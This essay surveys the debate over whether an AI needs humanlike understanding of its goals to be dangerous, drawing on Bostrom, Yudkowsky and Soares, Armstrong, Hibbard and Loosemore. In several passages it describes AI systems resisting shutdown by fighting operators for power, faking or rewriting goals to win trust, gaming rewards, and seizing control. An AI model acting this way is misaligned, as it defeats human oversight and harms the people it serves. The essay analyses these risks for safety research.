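# Must an AI Understand Its Goals in Human Terms to Pursue Them Dangerously?

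## What the question asks

People who study the risks of artificial intelligence disagree about how much a machine has to understand before it becomes dangerous. Some think an AI system could do serious harm while pursuing a goal that it does not feel, conceive or interpret as a person would. Others think that real goals require a humanlike mind, that a machine clever enough to do great damage would also understand what its makers meant, or that systems trained on human writing acquire human concepts. They also disagree about whether pursuing a goal makes a system indifferent to what people value.

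The puzzle game Sokoban gives a small example. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid onto marked targets, and one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 250 million moves of this game by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. Nobody built a planner into the network. The researchers then trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to predict from the network's internal activity where it would later move and which way it would push each box.

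The readings looked like plans, with chains of arrows running from boxes to targets. On one board, the plan first took a box along the obvious short route, which could not work, then changed a few steps later to a longer route. To test whether the plans affected the network's behavior, the researchers built levels with a short path and a long one, and altered the network's activity so that it encoded "never step here" along the short path and the right first turn for the long one. When they did this at the last layer, the network solved the level by the long path 98.8% of the time, compared with 27.8% for random alterations of similar size.

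So the network pursues an outcome competently, and plans inside it steer its moves. It receives the board as an 8×8×7 block of numbers, and nobody can say what a box on a target means to it, if anything. The probes recover routes, but they don't show whether anything in the network corresponds to the solved puzzle being good. The network solves puzzles either way. It is harmless because it can act only on a board of 64 squares, whereas the argument is about systems with more room to act.

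### Four readings of "in human terms"

The phrase has at least four meanings, and it is easy to slide from one to another in mid-argument.

One is *experience*, meaning that the system feels that it wants something. *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to the AI-risk book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, uses the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's programmers understood its code in detail, so one can be fairly sure it took no pleasure in chess. A human who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue played without that desire. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly objects to calling a machine's useful sub-goals "drives", because the word suggests a felt urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but nobody would call that a drive.

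On the *intent* reading, an AI understands a goal if it knows what its makers meant by it. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that a system that predicts the world well enough would know this. It therefore rejects the familiar story in which an AI pursues its task until everyone is dead, never knowing that people would have wanted something else. The book's concern is that a superintelligence "won't care what we want, not that it won't know".

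"In human terms" can also refer to *concepts*, in which case the question is whether the goal is built out of concepts that people have. On this reading, the stock examples of alien goals are rather human. Bostrom imagines machines that only count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or compute digits of pi, or maximise the number of paperclips. These machines are strange because they pursue nothing else, but "grain of sand" and "paperclip" are our concepts. A goal that was foreign in this sense would be more like placing a high value on some statistical pattern in sensor data that no language has a word for.

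On the last reading, *psychology*, the system has a human model, which represents people's preferences, judgement or behaviour. After beating an early version of Deep Blue in 1996, Kasparov wrote that he could work out the machine's priorities and adjust his play, but that it could not do the same to him. He thought this might have been his biggest advantage. A year later he lost to a later version that still found its moves by search. The match is weak evidence about contests in which people can hide things, because both sides in chess can see every piece.

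A real system can have a goal defined by a human concept without thinking or feeling about it as a human would. Deep Blue had no feelings about winning and no theory of Kasparov, but its programmers wrote in the human concept of "checkmate". The claim that an AI must understand its goals in human terms to be dangerous could therefore be true on one reading and false on another.

### Predicting and ranking

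An *objective* is the rule or function a system uses to rank outcomes or actions. A *world model* is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of the system's own actions.

Some engineers build prediction and valuation as separate parts. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes Dreamer, a learning program with three neural networks. The world model predicts the results of possible actions, a critic estimates how valuable each result is, and an actor chooses actions that lead to the valuable ones. *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next* (2026) gives an everyday example, a simulated task with a bowl of red and yellow paint. The world model predicts that mixing will produce orange, and that a command to focus on orange paint will fail while there is none. Both predictions are correct,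 but they don't determine which action to take. That depends on the critic, which gives a higher value to the state in which the orange paint exists.

If we keep that world model but train a new critic that counts orange paint as a failure, the predictions stay the same and the behaviour reverses. A world model could likewise represent a fact about human suffering accurately, with no effect on what the system pursues.

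Predicting and ranking are different jobs, but one network can do both, and most networks don't divide them cleanly. Dreamer's world model also predicts rewards. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines a critic whose only job was to estimate value in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional Minecraft, and finds that it had formed its own world model. The Sokoban network has no separate world model either.

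There is a formal argument that competence at many goals brings prediction with it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, treat a simple goal as a set of states that the agent must steer its environment into, and chain such goals into sequences of up to $n$ steps. Suppose that on every such task the agent's chance of success is at least $(1-\delta)$ times the best possible. Then its choices alone are enough to reconstruct the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

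$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to give the agent a goal of the form "achieve this or that" and observe which option it pursues, since a competent agent pursues the likelier one. For an event with a 50% chance of happening and an agent that falls at most 10% short of the best possible performance, the event's probability can be estimated to within about 0.11 using sequences of 51 steps, and to within about 0.05 using 201 steps.

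The proof assumes a finite world with fixed rules that the agent sees in full. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their world. The proof does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results, and agents can fail to learn about rare events. The reconstructed model contains no reward, so although the theorem shows that a broadly capable agent has to know how its world behaves, it does not establish what the agent uses that knowledge for.

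### Final and instrumental goals

A *final goal* is what a system pursues for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is what it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. These terms are easier to define than to apply to a trained system, as Dreamer's best-known result illustrates. Hafner and colleagues set Dreamer to find diamonds in Minecraft, which takes a long chain of gathering and crafting. For a human player with that aim, getting a wooden pickaxe is only an instrumental goal. But Dreamer got one point the first time in each episode that it obtained each of twelve items, from a log through the pickaxes to the diamond, so a wooden pickaxe earned the same reward as a diamond.

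Dreamer's behaviour doesn't show whether making a pickaxe is a final goal or an instrumental one. Collecting extra units of an item is more clearly instrumental, because they earned no reward but the agent had to learn to collect several of some items to reach the next one. Staying healthy could be both, since the agent was penalised a hundredth of a point for each heart it lost and had to stay alive to find diamonds. The usual result of an episode would not have revealed the aim either. Every Dreamer agent found at least one diamond during training, but by the end they were finding them in only 0.4% of episodes. Dreamer 4, the version in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), follows a sequence of prompts through the intermediate tasks, so the people who wrote the sequence did part of the means-to-end reasoning.

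### What counts as having a goal

Defining a goal by its function, as whatever plays a certain part in producing behaviour, prejudges the question least. A system is *goal-directed* if it acts to bring about an outcome and changes course when something blocks the first route. Bostrom notes that a set of motivations may have to be integrated with an agent's decision processes before the agent "has" them. A line of text in memory such as "protect the patients" is not a goal if no computation ever uses it.

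*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) makes the idea stricter by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to fit a pipe and block the water is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A mouse can adapt. Suppose it is on an icy row of three squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and a one-in-four chance of slipping the wrong way. Going right gets it the cheese 70% of the time. If the cheese is then usually on the left, and the mouse learns this, it goes left.

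A thermostat fails the test because it would carry on as before if its heater were converted into a cooler, although its designers would have built it differently had they known. Most trained networks also fail, since they stop learning when training ends, and Kenton and colleagues accept that the agent is therefore often the training process rather than the resulting network. The Sokoban network can re-plan when walls appear or vanish, but there is little reason to expect the frozen network to cope if pushing a box suddenly began to pull it. It has a goal on the looser definition but probably not on the strict one. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) also excludes the thermostat, and requires only that a system have freedom in how it pursues its goals, even if it did not choose them.

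*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) raises an objection to all such tests. Any system with outputs can count as goal-directed under some description, so anyone who says that it *really* has a goal is relying on a further principle, such as how useful the description is. That seems correct, but usefulness is a reasonable principle when the subject is harm. If we say the Sokoban network is trying to get the boxes onto the targets, we can predict what it will do on a new board, whereas saying the rock is trying to block the pipe lets us predict nothing further about the rock.

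Philosophers who hold that real goals require a humanlike mind reject the functional definition. For them, the Sokoban network has a goal only figuratively, however much it re-routes.

### Two kinds of harm

A system that computes digits of pi might draw so much electricity that a nearby hospital loses power. The patients would be harmed as a *side effect*. No one opposes the system, so it does not have to outwit anyone, and it could do this damage with no representation of people at all. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) classes negative side effects under the problem of getting a machine to work towards the right goals.

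Now the operators notice and move to cut the system's power. If the system acts to keep its power, the harm comes through a *contest for control*. Everitt and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, which makes no reference to anything human. They infer that when two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the much more intelligent one will typically succeed. *Instrumental convergence* is the thesis that many different final goals would all give a system reason to enter such contests.

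The two kinds of harm may have different requirements. To cause harm as a side effect, a machine needs power over the physical world and a lack of restraint. To win a contest against people who are trying to stop it, a machine plausibly needs some ability to predict them, which makes the psychology reading of the question relevant. The first kind of harm can also turn into the second, as when the operators try to switch the machine off.

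### Indifference, ignorance and hostility

Suppose a system ranks outcomes by $G + wH$, where $G$ measures how far it has achieved its task, $H$ measures human welfare, and $w$ is the weight on welfare. *Indifference* is $w = 0$. *Hostility* is $w < 0$, so the system counts human suffering as a gain. *Ignorance* is a fault or gap in the world model, rather than a value of $w$: the model fails to predict what an action will do to $H$.

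If $w$ is positive and the system is ignorant, telling it about the harm should help. If $w$ is zero, the information doesn't change its ranking, and if $w$ is negative, the information makes matters worse. A system can be ignorant about people without being generally stupid. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that a world model only has to capture the properties that matter for its purpose. The Sokoban network, for example, is very good at Sokoban even though it is both ignorant of people and indifferent to them.

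Hostility is the assumption that most needs an argument. If Anyone Builds It treats the idea that overworked AIs will take revenge on their owners as *anthropomorphism*, which means assuming without argument that a system thinks or feels as a human does. An indifferent system can still behave in ways that look hostile. For example, the pi-computing machine fights its operators for its power supply, but it gains only electricity by defeating them.

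### Two claims

Two claims are in dispute. The first is that an AI system could do serious harm in pursuit of a goal that it does not understand in human terms. The second is that pursuing a goal makes a system indifferent to human values. People often make both claims together, but the first is about what is possible, so a single convincing case would establish it. The second is a generalisation, and a single capable system that pursued its task while giving real weight to human welfare would refute it.

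An engineer might accept the first claim and reject the second. She thinks a system with no feelings and no grasp of anyone's intentions could wreck a power grid, but she also thinks she could build one whose objective includes a large positive $w$. Her colleague might do the reverse. He believes every optimiser gives zero weight to whatever its objective leaves out, and that objectives always leave out most of what people value. But he also believes that doing serious harm requires beating people in a contest, that winning requires a deep model of human minds, and that a system with such a model would understand its own goal in human terms.

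The *orthogonality thesis* is Bostrom's claim that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal. It supports the first claim and, if anything, counts against the second, because those goals include ones that involve human welfare.

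## The view that a dangerous goal needs no human understanding

The orthogonality thesis would be false if "intelligence" included good judgement about what is worth wanting, so its defenders use the word more narrowly. Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He uses the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except when it will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but argues that the man could still be a brilliant planner, able for example to schedule all his dental work for Tuesdays.

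With intelligence defined this way, a system could be clever enough to do great damage while pursuing a goal no person would see the point of. Besides Bostrom, the best-known defenders of this view are Stuart Armstrong, his colleague at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They think a dangerous AI could know a great deal about people without that knowledge affecting its goals.

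### The titanium cube argument

In *Orthogonality*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares base their central argument on the example of someone who desperately needs money to feed a family and can earn it by making tiny titanium cubes. To do the job well, this person has to predict how many cubes each plan would yield and search for plans that yield a lot. Making cubes is boring, but the person won't stop because of that, since stopping wouldn't feed the family.

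Let $C(\pi)$ be the number of cubes that a plan $\pi$ would produce. The person wants the plan that earns the most money, and if every cube earns the same amount, that is the plan with the highest $C(\pi)$. The money only gives the person a reason to carry out that plan. A second mind could make the same predictions, run the same search, and carry out the plan with the highest $C(\pi)$ without being paid. It should be as good at making cubes as the person was. Cubes are this mind's final goal, so it has no further purpose that they could fail to serve.

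The cube-maker has no false belief to correct, according to If Anyone Builds It's *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, although many people feel that anything so clever would notice that happiness is worth more than cubes. The AI may be better than any human at working out which action would create the most happiness, and it could get top marks in an ethics exam, but it doesn't choose its actions on that basis. The argument also applies to an AI with more than one goal. It could have many preferences that a few stars' worth of energy would satisfy, and use everything else to make cubes.

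Yudkowsky and Soares put the reader in the cube-maker's position by imagining birds who feel deeply that a nest should contain a prime number of stones, such as thirteen but not nine. A human can work out which numbers are prime and predict the birds' verdict on any nest, but would feel no urge to add or remove a stone.

The example assumes that knowing what others value does not by itself produce a motive. David Hume held more generally that beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Hume's view supports Bostrom's, but Bostrom doesn't rely on it, since an agent might have a desire strong enough to override any motive its beliefs produce. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, however, argues that a smart and rational enough mind would see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

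Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, describes ways to assemble agents with strange goals. A gun to the head may make a person work hard at almost anything without changing their intelligence. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the victim into one program. The gunman is a simple routine that measures progress towards some goal, such as making cubes, and punishes or erases the rest of the program, the victim, if it falls short. This is close to what he needs, but the victim still wants most to survive. Making cubes is only an instrumental goal for it, and if it were clever enough to disable the gunman, it would presumably stop making them.

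His other main construction avoids that problem. Suppose someone builds an "oracle", a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the consequences of actions, and connects it to an AI of human-level ability whose goal is to make cubes. The AI asks the oracle what each plan would lead to and picks the one that yields the most cubes. Together they amount to a superintelligent cube-maker. Anyone who thinks superintelligence rules out such a goal must therefore also claim that nobody could build the oracle. That would be odd, because any superintelligence must be able to predict the consequences of its own actions.

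All these constructions start from a task that a person could describe. They make a good case on the experience reading, since nothing in the cube-maker's design requires it to feel anything. They give less support to a goal made of concepts that no human has, because "titanium cube" is a human concept. Armstrong concludes that his methods could almost certainly give an AI of human ability any goal that humans can comprehend.

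### Winning without wanting to win

The cube argument depends on separating a calculation from the motive for doing it, which may not always be possible. The two are hard to separate in people, and a mind that cared only about cubes might lack the curiosity or persistence of a good engineer.

Defenders of this view cite Deep Blue as a real machine that succeeded without a human kind of motive. In 1989 Kasparov told an interviewer, "Never shall I be beaten by a machine!" He explained that he counted intuition and imagination as part of intelligence. Then, in the first game of his 1996 match, the early version of Deep Blue pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily take it. The sacrifice broke up his pawn structure and opened the board, the sort of long-term advantage he thought a computer could not see. *If Anyone Builds It* recounts that he called the move "a wonderful and extremely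 human move".

Deep Blue found its moves by search. Roughly, a program of this kind tries the moves available to it, then the opponent's replies, then its own answers to those replies, and so on. It scores the positions at the end of these sequences and picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent also plays well. If a broken pawn structure tends to lead to lost pawns later in the game, a program that searches far enough ahead will find those losses, even if it has no general concept of why the structure is bad.

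According to IBM's account, *Deep Blue*, the machine had 32 processors and could search 200 million chess positions per second. *If Anyone Builds It* gives a speed of two billion, which looks like a slip. Kasparov was right that a human needs intuition to play at that level, but he wrongly thought that a machine without intuition would play like a human who lacked it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to expecting a robot arm to fail because it has no blood.

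They also grant that Kasparov was partly right. Modern chess programs such as Stockfish combine search with a neural network that evaluates a position without looking ahead, and they play much worse if either part is removed. Something like intuition therefore helps a great deal in chess, even though Deep Blue beat the world champion without it. Human understanding might likewise help a machine with other tasks without being required.

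Deep Blue is still limited evidence for the cube argument. Its makers specified what counted as winning, and the rules of chess are few and completely known. It never had to decide what was worth learning or keep a project going for months. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, from an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, offers an answer to the worry about curiosity. An AI that wants paperclips doesn't need to enjoy science, as long as it can see that research now will mean more paperclips later. This is plausible, but Deep Blue's success at chess doesn't establish it.

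### Neither a person nor a runaway lawnmower

Yudkowsky and Soares call Kasparov's error in 1989 *mechanomorphism*, which means treating an AI as a "mere machine" and concluding that its mind can't work because it isn't humanlike. They see it as the counterpart of anthropomorphism, the mistake of concluding that a mind must be humanlike because it works. Both rest on the assumption that the human way of thinking is the only one.

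Their example of anthropomorphism, which Bostrom also uses, is the old science-fiction magazine cover showing a bug-eyed monster carrying off a beautiful woman. The artist found her attractive and apparently assumed that a giant insect would too. Bostrom thinks an AI could be even less like us than an alien, because an alien that had evolved would probably care about food, injury and perhaps its offspring, whereas an AI need not.

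The mechanomorphic picture of an AI disaster is a runaway lawnmower that carries on with its task because it can't tell that anything is wrong. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this picture even though it leads to their own conclusion. The AI they worry about would know what people wanted and not care, like the imaginary spam filter in *AI risk* that understands that its makers didn't want it to kill everyone. Some stories combine the mechanomorphic mistake with the mistake of giving machines human emotions. In *The Matrix*, the machines are cold and logical, but their disgust at human emotion is itself an emotional reaction.

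Yudkowsky and Soares instead expect a new kind of mind that, as a complicated result of its training, does strange things nobody asked for. They think it would probably be indifferent to us. It is good advice to distrust the familiar pictures of AI as a person or a lawnmower, but an AI unlike either could still give some weight to human welfare. The prediction of indifference depends on a separate argument about training.

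### Weak and strong forms of the thesis

The orthogonality thesis is false if taken literally, as Armstrong points out. An agent that wants to be much less intelligent won't stay intelligent for long, and one whose goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down won't function. Armstrong sets such cases aside and defends the narrower claim that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other final goal.

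Arbital separates a weak form from a strong one. The weak form is that if a goal is achievable, some possible agent pursues it. The strong form adds that the agent needs no special twist or blind spot, so pursuing the goal is only as hard as the task itself. Some tasks are impossible for anyone, such as making the number of apples on a table both odd and even. But if aliens offered a million dollars for every paperclip, and people could work out how to make them in huge numbers, the strong form implies that an agent that simply wants paperclips could be at least as good at making them.

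How dangerous such an agent would be depends greatly on which form is true. The weak form could be true even if every paperclip-maker had to be slow, or had to have a defect that stopped it from noticing how pointless its goal was. Such a system might be no match for people, or for AIs without the defect. The strong form, which is the one that makes strange goals frightening, rules out any need for such handicaps.

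People sometimes argue for the thesis from the number of possible minds, but there may be theorems about what even a vast space of minds can contain. The argument is that if it takes a million bits to describe a mind, there are $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible descriptions, so a claim that *no* mind has a certain property has that many chances to be wrong. The same reasoning would suggest that some brilliant mind believes 2 + 2 = 5. A critic in Arbital's *I'm skeptical of Orthogonal* compares it to expecting some integer to have two different prime factorisations because there are so many integers.

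The objection works well against the counting argument but is much weaker against the example of a mind that wants cubes. A mind that believes 2 + 2 = 5 will miscount its materials and do worse at almost anything it tries, but wanting cubes doesn't lead to such errors, because a mind with that goal can have the same beliefs as everyone else.

Still, the strong form is less certain than its defenders sometimes suggest. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who joined the discussion on Arbital, thought that 99% confidence in it was far too high. Perhaps only certain goals can remain stable in a powerful system, for example because training can be reliably supervised only for goals about the system's own sensory data. Christiano thought such a limit was much more likely to rule out human values than the goal of making paperclips. If he is right, it could be bad news for the thesis to be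 false.

### An agent that gains by changing its goal

A goal also has to last to remain dangerous. The usual argument for why it would last is that an agent judges any change to its goal by the goal it has now. Arbital's example is Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he could foresee the murders. A paperclip-maker would likewise refuse to become kind, since a kinder version of itself would make fewer paperclips.

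*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes a case in which the same reasoning leads to the opposite choice. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and a utility function is a numerical objective.) The AGI's only goal is to make paperclips, but its programmers can still turn it off. It could promise to look after them, but they would see that it had no reason to keep the promise once they could no longer turn it off. So it rewrites its objective to give equal weight to paperclips and to the programmers' desires. Later it makes its code easier to read so that they can see the change is real.

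An AGI that wants only paperclips can sometimes expect to make more of them by changing its goal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it would make 1,000 tonnes if left alone, but expects a 90% chance that the programmers will turn it off before it makes any. If it keeps its goal, it will make 100 tonnes on average. If the new objective halves its output but removes the danger of being turned off, it will make 500 tonnes. Its original goal therefore gives it a reason to stop caring only about paperclips. It would then no longer want to turn everyone's atoms into paperclips by the time it had the power to do so.

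The trick works only if other agents can affect the AGI and can see at least part of its objective. The AGI would do even better by faking the change than by making it, so the other agents need evidence that is hard to forge.

Miller and colleagues present this story as a counterexample to orthogonality because the AGI's decision to change its goal depends on its intelligence. They acknowledge that it could also count as an exception to the rule that agents protect their goals, which seems the better description. Bostrom's 2012 paper already lists winning the trust of others as a reason for an agent to change its final goals. Armstrong says he is trying to show only that the combinations of goals and intelligence can exist, not that the two can vary freely over time. The story doesn't contradict that, but it does refute the stronger idea that a clever agent will always keep the goal it started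 with.

It offers only limited comfort. Miller and colleagues accept that the full thesis applies to an AGI that is by far the most powerful agent around, because such an AGI needs nobody's trust. They also consider many AGIs of similar power competing for scarce resources, where falling slightly behind means death. Each would give up nearly all of its original goal for whatever helped it survive among the others, and nothing in that process favours concern for people.

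### From possible to likely

None of these arguments shows that training will produce a cube-maker. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis is about what is logically possible, and that it could still be hard in practice to give a superintelligent agent a chosen goal. Armstrong expects real designers to aim at a narrow range of goals. He thinks the thesis matters to them mainly as a warning that high intelligence won't guarantee good goals.

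*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers often take the orthogonality thesis to claim much more than it does. Because "orthogonal" sounds like "uncorrelated", they can easily come to think of an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, nearly all of which would be disastrous for us. In a small poll by the essay's author, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. When the author worded the question differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. These numbers are too small and too sensitive to wording to show how common the confusion is.

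The essay's main point is still correct, because a mind can be possible and yet very unlikely to result from any process people would use. The essay offers two suggestions, only as reasons to treat the question as open. Nearly all developers want AI that is compatible with human life, and such AI might be no harder to build than any other kind. It might also be impossible to model social behaviour well without some real sense of social responsibility. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) goes further and calls the separation of intelligence from values unrealistic.

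There is some evidence on the optimistic side. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses goal misgeneralisation, in which a system that behaved well in training pursues a different goal in new surroundings. It argues that no known example comes close to what a catastrophe would require, and that many examples involve very simple systems. It also points out that current language models can explain why such goals would be mistaken. Yudkowsky and Soares would not find the last point reassuring, because their cube-maker could give the same explanation and keep making cubes. The lack of severe cases is better evidence, but it covers only the systems that people had built and studied by mid-2026.

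Defenders of the orthogonality thesis reply that the likelihood depends on how people make AI systems, and that the thesis was never meant to settle it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that every way of growing an AI makes some preferences easier to instil and others harder. Gradient descent, the current method, adjusts the numbers inside a network little by little to improve its results in training. They think it makes only complex, weird and unintended preferences especially easy to instil. Bostrom, by contrast, expected in 2012 that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build than one with humanlike values. The thesis is compatible with either forecast, and with that of a developer who expects training to work as planned.

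## The view that a capable system would grasp what its makers meant

A developer could have a better reason for confidence than trust in the training process. To do great harm, an AI would have to understand the world very well, including what its makers wanted. An AI that took "make people happy" to mean "drug everyone" would presumably be confused about much else, and people would have little trouble stopping it. This argument concerns the intent reading of "in human terms".

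### Smiling faces

In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, proposed building machines whose basic emotion would be love for all humans. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their values, so that they would be rewarded when people were happy and punished when people were unhappy.

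Yudkowsky objected that things other than happy people could satisfy such a recogniser. He suggested that a euphoric drug would do it, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard (2003) quotes and answers that message in an email headed *Re: SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*. In a later book chapter, Yudkowsky asked whether the AI would fill the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces.

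Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this story contradictory because it requires an AI that is clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He pointed out that even simple neural networks could learn the difference.

In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Yudkowsky (2006) replied that an AI *is* its code, and isn't handed the code to review and return if the code does the wrong thing. He argued that while the AI is young and weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. By the time it can make them, its programmers' frowns count for very little against the huge number of faces.

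He also distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them as a person would. Any computer can tell a photograph of a smiling woman from a smiley face, because the pixels differ, but this difference doesn't determine which of them counts as a smile. If the training examples are three human smiles marked "yes" and some frowns, cats and boats marked "no", a rule that accepts only human smiles fits them, and so does a rule that also accepts smiley faces.

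Yudkowsky, in *Magical Categories* (2008), counts the rules a learner could adopt for sorting images into "yes" and "no". A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are $2^{65{,}536}$ possible images and $2^{2^{65{,}536}}$ such rules. Each labelled image eliminates only half of the remaining rules, so even a million labels leave far more than anyone could list. Which rule the learner adopts depends on how it generalises. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a story that he admits may never have happened. The US Army trained a network on 50 photographs of camouflaged tanks and 50 of empty forest. The network then classified 100 new photographs perfectly, but did no better than chance in the Pentagon's own tests. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on cloudy days and the forest ones on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

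Hibbard (2006), in a later email under the same heading, agreed that "classify in the same way humans do" was a better description of what he wanted. He still expected a superintelligence to do so, reasoning that nearly everyone agrees a molecular smiley face isn't a human, and that a mind rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. By then he had also given up hard-wiring in favor of a 2004 design in which the AI would keep relearning what happiness is, guided by people's agreement.

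The new design was a real improvement because its recogniser would keep learning. Yudkowsky accepted that a superintelligence could tell smiley faces from human smiles, but argued that this knowledge would be in its world model and would never change a hard-wired recogniser in its objective. He thought that the new design would fail too, because the AI could mass-produce things resembling programmers who say "Yes, that's happiness!" He added that even a perfect smile recogniser would lead to disaster, since the AI could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. The AI would identify smiles correctly, but smiles were only a sign of what people wanted.

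Hibbard later put his claim more generally, saying in *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (Muehlhauser and Hibbard, 2012) that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity's existence is intelligent enough to learn human values. Luke Muehlhauser then ran the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. He largely agreed with Hibbard, but replied that "capability does not imply motivation". He thought getting the first superintelligence to learn human values and maximise them would be like getting the first atomic bomb to explode in the shape of an elephant.

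Hibbard answered that every reasonable person gives human extinction the lowest possible value, so a reasonable model of human values would do the same. He worried more about an AI that knew exactly what its rich and powerful owners wanted and dominated everyone else on their behalf. That worry tends to support Muehlhauser, because such an AI could understand everyone's values and still serve only a few people.

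### The dopamine drip

*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) gives the most developed version of the argument. Its title refers to a scenario by the writer and scientist Gary Marcus, in which a computer programmed to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on an intravenous drip of dopamine. We would question the sanity of a person who seriously proposed something like this as the best route to universal happiness, and Loosemore finds it odd to call a machine with the same idea superintelligent.

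Loosemore's main objection is that these stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI, once it reaches a conclusion, cannot consider that its own reasoning may have gone wrong. But a superintelligence, he argues, would know many ways its reasoning can fail. Its abstract concepts have imprecise boundaries, its probability estimates may be wrong, and it has to cut its searches short, so a conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop. Loosemore imagines the programmers telling the AI that the drip plan is an error of this kind. The story works only if the AI replies that it doesn't care, and he thinks no coherent mind could know so well that it makes mistakes and still act as if it were infallible.

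In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version from 2015, Loosemore adds that if the AI ignores such a glaring inconsistency now, it has probably done so since it was first switched on, and that it is hard to see how such a machine could have become superintelligent.

Loosemore blames the problem on logic-based designs, in which an AI stores explicit statements about the world, each with a degree of truth, and its goals are statements of the same kind. The AI takes the action it calculates has the highest expected score, so one badly written goal can lead to disaster. He contrasts this with "swarm relaxation", in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy as many weak constraints as they can. There, "make people happy" might be one constraint among thousands, alongside others that reflect what people say they want, how they react to force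 and what they normally call happiness. The drip plan would violate so many of these that the system wouldn't settle on it.

Loosemore says that nobody has ever built a logic-based system with human-level general intelligence, whereas about seven billion swarm-relaxation systems exist, since he counts every human being as one. He was right to doubt the logic-based approach, as today's language models are neural networks, which have much more in common with swarm-relaxation systems than with logic-based ones.

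But it doesn't follow that they are safe. The AI in Yudkowsky's smiley-face story had a neural network at its core too. And Loosemore's seven billion examples include people who know exactly what others want and hurt them anyway. Spreading a system's values over many weak constraints protects against a single badly worded goal, but it won't help if few of those constraints concern other people's welfare.

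### Pinker and Mitchell

The psychologist Steven Pinker brought the argument to a wide readership in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). He finds stories of AI disaster implausible because they assume that engineers brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would be foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it. They also assume that an AI could work out how to rewire brains and still misunderstand a simple instruction. Pinker considers balancing conflicting goals and interpreting words in context to be part of intelligence.

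His point about testing doesn't depend on what the AI understands, and it is weaker than it looks. Hibbard's original machine would pass its tests, because a weak AI can get smiles only by pleasing people.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell begins *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (Quanta Magazine, 2022) with a command on the old computer where she learned to program. When she got an error, she could type DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", and the machine would guess what she had meant, often correctly. Her more recent examples turned out less well. In one, a programmer wanted his robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into furniture, so he connected it to a neural network that rewarded speed and penalised collisions of the front bumper, and the robot learned to drive backwards.

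Mitchell doubts that a machine could surpass people at every cognitive task and still lack common sense, which is close to Loosemore's complaint. She also doubts that anyone could simply insert a goal into an intelligent system. Human intelligence is closely tied to our goals, our sense of self and our culture, so she expects that an AI's goals would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing. This is a good objection to the idea that a programmer could type "make paperclips" into a finished superintelligence. It is less reassuring about what goals the machine would end up with, because an upbringing very different from ours might produce very different goals.

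DWIM also illustrates what the argument leaves out. The machine acted on its guess about what the user meant because its designers had programmed it to. A cleverer machine would guess better, but somebody would still have to make it act on its guess.

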